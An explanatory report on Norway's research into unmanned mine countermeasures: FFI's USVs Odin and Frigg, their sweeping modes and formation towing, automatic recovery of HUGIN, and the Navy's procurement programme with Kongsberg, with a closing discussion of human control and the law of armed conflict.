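Where hunting will not work, the Navy has to sweep. Fardal and Nakjem distinguish two ways of doing this. In mine setting mode, the sweep produces signals strong enough to trigger the mine, which requires some knowledge of how the enemy has set it. In target simulation mode, the sweep imitates the ship that the Navy wants to send through, so that any mine set to attack that ship should explode. This requires the Navy to know its own ship well instead of the enemy's mine. The water is then safe only for ships like the one imitated, because a mine that did not react to a small naval ship might still react to a large tanker.

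For mine setting mode, FFI uses one USV towing a straight cable. The cable sends a current into the seawater through one electrode and takes it back through another, which creates a magnetic field around the cable. For target simulation mode, two USVs sail side by side and tow a closed loop of cable between them, so the current stays inside the cable. Cross cables at the front and back complete the loop, and floats hold it up. In both modes, the boats can also tow acoustic sources.

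Towing the sources well behind the boats protects the boats from the explosion and gives the field the right shape. The crew clips the gear to the USVs outside the minefield, so the boats do not have to launch it themselves. According to Fardal and Nakjem, the closed loop takes longer to launch and recover than the straight cable. In 2018, FFI tested a loop with two acoustic sources, apparently towed by the naval vessels KNM Mjølner and KNM Sleipner. In 2019, two USVs towed a sweep at 8 knots after a launch from land.

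### Are lightweight sources strong enough?

The Alta-class minesweepers can imitate large merchant ships. An 11-metre boat has much more difficulty doing this because it can carry less and has less power for the signal sources. The European Defence Agency's first project on the problem built demonstrators. FFI led the second, which ran from March 2018 to June 2021, with partners from Poland, Finland and Germany as well as Thales Norway. *Modular Lightweight Minesweeping II* (Cleophas, Fardal and colleagues, 2021) summarises the second project.

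The Polish partner supplied three floating modules with coils and electrodes. An operator can imitate different ships by setting the current in each coil and electrode separately and changing the distance between the modules. The Finnish company Patria supplied an acoustic source that produces ship-like noise between 10 and about 100 hertz. It weighs 350 kilograms in air, which is heavy for a small boat to handle.

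The project partners used computer simulations to calculate what signals the sources should produce and whether those signals would make a generic model of a mine explode. In sea trials, they measured the signals the sources actually produced, using sensors for sound and for magnetic and electric fields. The trials took place in August 2020 at Aschau, a German naval test range where the water is about 21 metres deep. The partners got useful measurements on eight of the 11 days and lost the rest to technical problems and bad weather.

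The best result came when the partners towed the three Polish modules and the Finnish source together and recorded a realistic magnetic, electric and acoustic signature. Cleophas and colleagues report that the equipment could repeatedly produce the expected signals, but that these were not yet strong enough. This is a serious limitation, since a mine may not react to a weak signal, however accurate it is. The trials involved no live mines, so only the simulations can indicate whether a mine would have exploded. As of 2021, the project team knew of no fully developed operational system that combined USVs with lightweight sources.

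### Keeping two boats in formation

The closed loop works only if Odin and Frigg stay the right distance apart, typically about 40 metres. If they drift together, the loop loses its shape, and if they drift apart, they strain the cable. Forty metres is about the radar's minimum range, so the boats rely on lidar instead. FFI has put a reflector on the mast, which gives the other boat's lidar one bright, fixed point to measure.

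Larsen and colleagues report that the lidar measures the partner's position to within centimetres. Each boat also sends its satellite position by radio, but this is accurate only to within metres and adds almost nothing. The software uses it mainly to check that the reflector it is tracking belongs to the partner. With the boats 40 metres apart, an error of a metre or two would not cause a collision, but if the reported position jumped back and forth by that much, the boats would keep correcting for movements that had not happened.

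The lidar does not measure speed directly. The software could calculate it from how far the reflector moves between two readings, but small errors in position would cause large errors in speed. If two readings a tenth of a second apart were each 5 centimetres off in opposite directions, the calculated speed would be wrong by 1 metre a second. Each boat therefore measures its own velocity with its inertial system and speed log, and sends it to the other. This works without satellites but needs a radio link. Larsen and colleagues suggest that radio beacons, range finders or cameras with markers might be simpler than lidar for keeping the boats in position.

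In September 2021 Odin and Frigg towed a closed-loop sweep in tight formation using this method. In September 2023 FFI demonstrated autonomous sweeping with two boats to the Ministry of Defence, which Larsen and colleagues call a success. They do not report how long either run lasted, how rough the sea was, how well the boats kept their spacing, or whether the sweep produced a signal that would have set off a mine. The two events are good evidence that the boats can tow the loop together, but much weaker evidence that they can clear a minefield.

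*Cooperative towing using USVs* (2018), a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), used a mathematical model of Odin to simulate one boat towing alone and two boats towing in formation. The simulated boat steered towards a point further along its path, which let it stay on course despite an ocean current. The thesis concluded that the concept was feasible, but that a usable system would need many more parts. The closed-loop tow at sea took place three years later.

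A later NTNU project with FFI dealt with messages that arrive late or not at all, a common problem when vehicles communicate by sound under water. The Research Council of Norway's project summary, *Autonomous heterogeneous fleets for naval mine countermeasure operations*, lists new methods for keeping formation despite such delays and for steering a towed load through unknown currents. It mentions theory, simulations and experiments but does not specify which results come from sea trials, so the clearest NTNU trial on FFI's own boats is still the one in the 2023 master's thesis on avoiding obstacles while towing in formation.

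### Picking up HUGIN on the move

HUGIN has limited range and would use much of its energy travelling from a ship far outside the minefield. A USV could carry it to the search area and bring it back. Picking it up is the difficult part, because both vehicles are moving and nobody is aboard to catch a line.

FFI fitted Frigg with the Stinger, a ramp that the Norwegian firm H. Henriksen designed and built and tested with FFI. Bitar, Rundhovde and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Underway AUV Recovery Using a USV*, describe how Frigg uses it to recover HUGIN automatically. Together with the account of the ramp in Hydro International's *This Is How an Unmanned Launch and Recovery System Operates* (2020), the procedure is roughly this:

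1. Frigg lowers the end of the ramp into the water.
2. Its lidar estimates HUGIN's position and velocity relative to the boat.
3. Frigg steers so that HUGIN's nose moves onto the ramp.
4. A hook on the nose catches a winch line, which the winch keeps taut.
5. The winch pulls HUGIN onto the ramp, and the ramp lifts it aboard.

Frigg launches HUGIN by letting it slide down the ramp. Frigg later carries HUGIN back to the crewed ship, where a crane can lift both out of the water together.

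The lidar has less to measure here than in formation sailing, because it can detect only the parts of HUGIN above the surface, and waves may hide those. Frigg also has to bring the ramp right up to HUGIN, so an error that would be harmless at 40 metres could make Frigg miss HUGIN or collide with it.

In full-scale FFI trials in May 2022, Frigg moved into position on its own to recover HUGIN, using lidar and data that HUGIN sent by radio. Neither FFI's published summary of the trials nor Larsen and colleagues give a success rate or sea state. Those figures matter most for this task because a recovery that works in a calm fjord may fail in waves, and each failure could leave a damaged HUGIN in or near a minefield. A year after the trials, Andersen still listed launching and recovering AUVs from a USV among FFI's main research areas.

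## How much of the research has reached the Navy?

The Navy's drone programme, P6359, moved from planning to procurement in 2023, while some of FFI's research was still under way. The programme is to buy the unmanned systems that will replace the Oksøy and Alta ships. HUGIN is already in service, but the public evidence for the surface boats is mainly budgets and plans.

### From trials to procurement

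Andersen divides the programme into a conceptual phase (2017–2020), a definition phase (2020–2022) and a project phase (2023–2028). The Navy also takes part in FFI's annual three-week development trials, which cover both the autonomy software and mine countermeasures operations. Andersen refers to the "valley of death", the stage at which a technology works in trials but has not yet become a product. The trials should help the drones get past this stage, because naval staff can discover an awkward procedure before the Navy pays for it. Andersen does not say what the Navy has changed as a result of the trials.

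In 2020, Fardal and Nakjem expected a first operational capability in 2025 and full capability in 2028. In 2023, Andersen gave the dates as 2026 and 2028. The one-year delay to the start left two years instead of three to get from the first drones to the complete force.

The Ministry of Defence chose Kongsberg as the main supplier for its unmanned minehunters in October 2023. MilitaryLeak's *Norwegian Ministry of Defence Picks Kongsberg for $405 Million Next-Gen Unmanned Minehunters* gives a cost frame of NOK 4,412 million, which is the most the Ministry may spend on the whole project and not the value of a contract with Kongsberg. The boats are to have hybrid propulsion and run on electricity alone in some situations, which makes them harder to detect. Kongsberg describes itself as the national industry lead and systems integrator, responsible for making the boats, underwater vehicles, sweeps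 and disposal weapons work together.

### A larger order

In April 2025 the Ministry asked Parliament to raise the cost frame by NOK 3,970 million, or about 83%, to NOK 8,737 million in 2025 kroner (Forsvarsdepartementet, *Investeringer i Forsvaret og andre saker*, 2025). Another NOK 335 million was to pay for building work at the naval bases Haakonsvern and Ramsund.

The Ministry considered its planned force too small for the new security situation. It wanted more systems so that a breakdown would be less likely to stop an operation and the Navy could send a force abroad while still training crews at home. External reviewers supported the larger order but pointed out risks to the schedule and the cost. The Ministry promised to follow up on these risks but did not describe them.

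Parliament's defence committee unanimously recommended the increase on 20 May 2025, in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra utenriks- og forsvarskomiteen om Investeringer i Forsvaret og andre saker* (2025). The committee added that drone technology was developing quickly and that P6359 should thoroughly consider solutions from the last few years, including those of small and medium-sized Norwegian firms. This suggests that the design the Navy had spent years defining with FFI and Kongsberg could already be becoming outdated.

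### What the Navy has received

The Finnish company Patria recently delivered an acoustic minesweeping system, SONAC ACS, to the Navy, and both have confirmed the delivery. The Navy has used the system since spring 2024, according to Naval News' *Patria delivers acoustic minesweeping systems to Royal Norwegian Navy*, which reproduces the company's press release. *Norwegian Navy Receives Patria Sonac ACS for USV-Based Minesweeping* reported in February 2025 that the deliveries were complete. The sweep replaced an older one that the Navy had retired. An operator chooses a ship's sound from a library or designs a new one, and the sweep reproduces it at frequencies from 7 hertz to 70 kilohertz.

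Patria had also supplied the acoustic source in the European project that FFI led, but the press release does not mention FFI. The new sweep weighs 400 to 500 kilograms in air, more than the 350-kilogram source in the European trials. The release describes it as suitable for USVs but does not say that the Navy tows it behind any. The Navy has thus received sweep gear that its future drones could use.

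FFI's own research has reached the Navy mainly in underwater systems. Kongsberg illustrates its mine countermeasures products with the crewed Oksøy class, which carries HUGIN, the Minesniper disposal weapon and Kongsberg's mission planning system. These ships, which the drones are to replace, are therefore the best evidence that the partnership can turn research into naval equipment.

It is harder to trace FFI's software into the new system. Kongsberg's *Advanced autonomous technologies* dates SITAR, the mine recognition software developed with FFI, to the mid-1990s. The K-Mate controller also has roots in FFI's work, but Kongsberg mentions neither Warpath nor HAL in its account of the mine countermeasures range. Kongsberg may use parts of them under other names, or it may have written its own software. FFI's published trials of Odin and Frigg tested FFI's software, so a different program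 would need its own trials.

Kongsberg expects to deliver the first HUGIN Edge, a new AUV specifically for mine countermeasures, in the first quarter of 2027, but does not name the buyer. It says the partners "are developing" the Norwegian drone force. The Ministry's 2025 proposal gives no delivery dates for P6359. None of these documents shows whether the Navy will reach its first capability in 2026, as planned, or whether it has received any of the programme's USVs.

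### Ships to carry the drones

The drones need a ship to carry them to the minefield, and Norway does not plan to build one just for that. Naval News' *Norway Unveils New Defence Plan, Commits to Frigate Program* (2024) describes a plan to replace seven classes of patrol vessels, corvettes, mine countermeasures ships and auxiliaries with 18 medium-sized ships for coastal waters and 10 large ones for the open sea, each size built to a standardised design. The defence minister's slides at Sjømilitære Samfund (2024), a naval society, list the four Oksøy and Alta ships among those to be replaced.

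The new ships will carry different equipment for different tasks. The minister's examples include missiles, anti-submarine systems, unmanned sensors, and a system for laying and clearing mines. A ship on mine duty would carry the drones and their control equipment. Because the ship stays outside the minefield, the Norwegian Defence Materiel Agency can follow the principle "as civilian as possible, as military as necessary", which Naval News' *Kongsberg and Salt Ship Design to design Norway’s Standardized Vessels* quotes from the agency's announcement.

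British plans give some idea of the space required. FW MAG's *The Kongsberg and Salt team has been selected to design* reports that the Royal Navy wants at least 1,000 square metres for cargo and missions, and expects later versions of its minehunting system to include three 11-metre USVs, the same length as Odin and Frigg. If each boat is about 3.5 metres wide, three would take up about 115 square metres, leaving most of the space for underwater vehicles, aerial drones, spare parts and room to move everything. A Norwegian ship may also need winches and deck space for the sweep, depending on whether its crew launches the gear or the USVs launch it in the minefield.

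The agency planned to finish the reference design by the end of 2026, sign a construction contract in 2027 or later and receive the first ship in 2030. The drones are supposed to be fully operational two years before that. Until the new ships arrive, the drones will have to operate from older ships, other available vessels or shore, and Kongsberg says all three are possible. A delay to the new ships would therefore not necessarily keep the drones out of use, though the Alta ships are already past their planned life of 25 years.

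Britain has also joined the ship programme, under the Lunna House Agreement, as UK Defence Journal's *UK joins Norway's mine warfare mothership project* reported. On 12 November 2026 it committed to buying three ships, with an option on three more and the first due in 2031, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *UK commits to buying three Norwegian standardised vessels* (2026). The ships will carry the Royal Navy's own minehunting drones, so the commitment is not evidence of how well Norway's drones work. It does show that another navy finds the mothership idea sensible, but it is also part of the agreement under which Norway is buying British frigates for £10 billion.

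### An off-the-shelf rival

Two smaller Norwegian firms, Eelume and Maritime Robotics, presented a different system in January 2026, eight months after the committee asked P6359 to consider such firms. Their boat, the Eelume WP960, can sail with or without a crew. It is close to Odin in size and power, at 9.6 metres long with two 315-horsepower engines and water jets. The main difference is that up to eight small AUVs search under water at the same time. Blueye Robotics supplies remotely operated drones for inspection, and a fourth company, Biodrone, is to provide the software that recognizes mines in the sensor data.

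Maritime Robotics' *Launching a new unmanned surface vessel for mine countermeasures* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid long development projects, because the parts already exist. More than 70 boats with the same hull are in use around the world. That is good evidence for the hull but not for the combination of boat, AUVs and recognition software, for which the company publishes no search rates or detection figures. Naval Today's *New mine-hunting system linking surface vessels and underwater robots unveiled in Norway* repeats the makers' description and adds no test results.

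Several small AUVs could cover an area faster than one large vehicle, and losing one would matter less. However, the announcement describes minehunting but not influence sweeping. Eelume's Thomas Nygaard says the system allows control over every threat "in any fjord", which is hard to reconcile with FFI's finding that more than half of the relevant Norwegian seabed is unsuitable for minehunting.

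The makers say that the WP960 fits the Navy's plans for standardised vessels, and a crane can lift it aboard from a single point. They also say that customers have booked it for its first missions, but they do not name the customers or mention a Navy order. The Navy could still use it alongside Kongsberg's system, for example to search smooth seabed while other boats sweep the difficult areas.

### Has Britain already done this?

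*Norway*, in the German naval magazine marineforum, calls the Norwegian concept sensational at first glance but, at second glance, no different from what the Royal Navy does with Arcims, a USV from Atlas Elektronik. It also mocks the space, quantum and hypersonic technology that the boats supposedly contain. This second criticism seems to rest on a misunderstanding, because MilitaryLeak lists those technologies as important for Norwegian defence in general, not as parts of the boats.

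The comparison with Arcims is fairer. Britain had also ordered unmanned sweeps by 2021, and both countries want to keep the crew outside the minefield. Kongsberg emphasizes this safe distance, the teaming of crewed and unmanned vessels, and the "sovereign" capability Norway will have. The first two do not distinguish Norway from Britain. National control may be valuable, since Norway could adapt the system to its own waters without depending on a foreign supplier, but it does not change how the boats work.

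FFI has a better claim to novelty for particular methods than for the general idea of clearing mines with drones. These methods include towing a closed loop with two USVs in formation, positioning by comparing radar images with the coastline, and recovering HUGIN with a moving USV. However, FFI has not published a comparison with Arcims, so it is unclear how many of these methods are unique or whether they clear mines better. Marineforum is right that the concept is not new, but it has not shown that FFI's system and Arcims are the same.

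### New tasks for the boats

The Navy wants USVs for more than the present mine programme. Forsvarsdepartementet's *Forsvarsløftet* (2026), a proposal to raise defence spending, includes a drone strategy for the whole defence sector. In July 2026 the chief of the Navy, Oliver Berdal, said the number of USVs would increase considerably in the near future (Brandt, 2026, *Slik vil han bruke moderne teknologi*). This is a statement of intent, not an order for a given number of boats.

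FFI had already begun to look at other uses. In 2024, its work on Warpath mainly supported project 1635, "New military applications for autonomous uncrewed surface vessels". Larsen and colleagues describe a scenario in which USVs have to find a particular vessel or object within a limited area, based on a description. Using a camera that can turn and zoom, a USV would first classify an object, for example as a boat. Its software would then compare the object's appearance with the description.

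An ordinary tracker uses position and movement to decide which object a new detection belongs to, so it may confuse two boats that pass close to each other. Warpath's tracker can also compare appearance, type, size and identity, so a red fishing boat should keep its track when a grey motorboat crosses its path. FFI has used similar methods to recognize objects from vehicles on land. At sea, waves, glare and a change in viewing angle could make the same boat look different.

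The boats would also share what they detect. When they are far apart, one has to send a description that is good enough for the other to recognize the object later. When they are close together and observe the same scene, they can do more:

- improve their estimates of their own positions
- cover each other's blind sectors, such as the one behind each boat's radar
- combine their measurements into a more detailed map and more reliable tracks

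One boat could act almost as an extra set of sensors for the other if the radio link between them were fast. With a slower link, each would process its own data and send only the results. Sharing also spreads mistakes, because if one boat misidentified a vessel, both could follow the wrong one.

In 2024 FFI mounted a phased array radar from Kongsberg Seatex on Frigg. The radar steers its beam electronically instead of turning an antenna. Larsen and colleagues consider it ideal for detecting aerial drones at short range and also intend to use it for mapping and safe navigation. They present all this work as plans or recent installations and give no results from the search scenario or the new radar.

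### Human control and the law

Rikke Seehuus, who leads research on autonomous systems at FFI, said at an event described by the industry network Ocean Autonomy Cluster that "there is a big difference between what is legal and what is possible." Seehuus sees FFI's role as finding out what is realistic and what industry can develop further. Camilla Guldahl Cooper, a professor at the Norwegian Defence University College, said at the same event that humans are always responsible for the use of military force, however advanced the technology.

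Mine clearance is one of the easier cases because the target is a weapon with nobody aboard, and the software does not choose a person or a crewed ship to attack. An operator fires the disposal charge, and a swept mine sets itself off. The operator can still mistake a harmless object for a mine, and the people in charge must still keep other vessels away from the explosion.

Project 1635 comes closer to that kind of decision, since its boats are meant to pick out one vessel or object among many. Larsen and colleagues describe finding and identifying the target, but not attacking it. If a navy armed such a boat, a wrong match could kill civilians, whom the law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish from military targets.

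If the boat loses radio contact with its operator during mine disposal, it can wait, because the mine will probably still be there when contact returns. An enemy ship may be gone by then, so a commander would have a much stronger reason to let the software decide.
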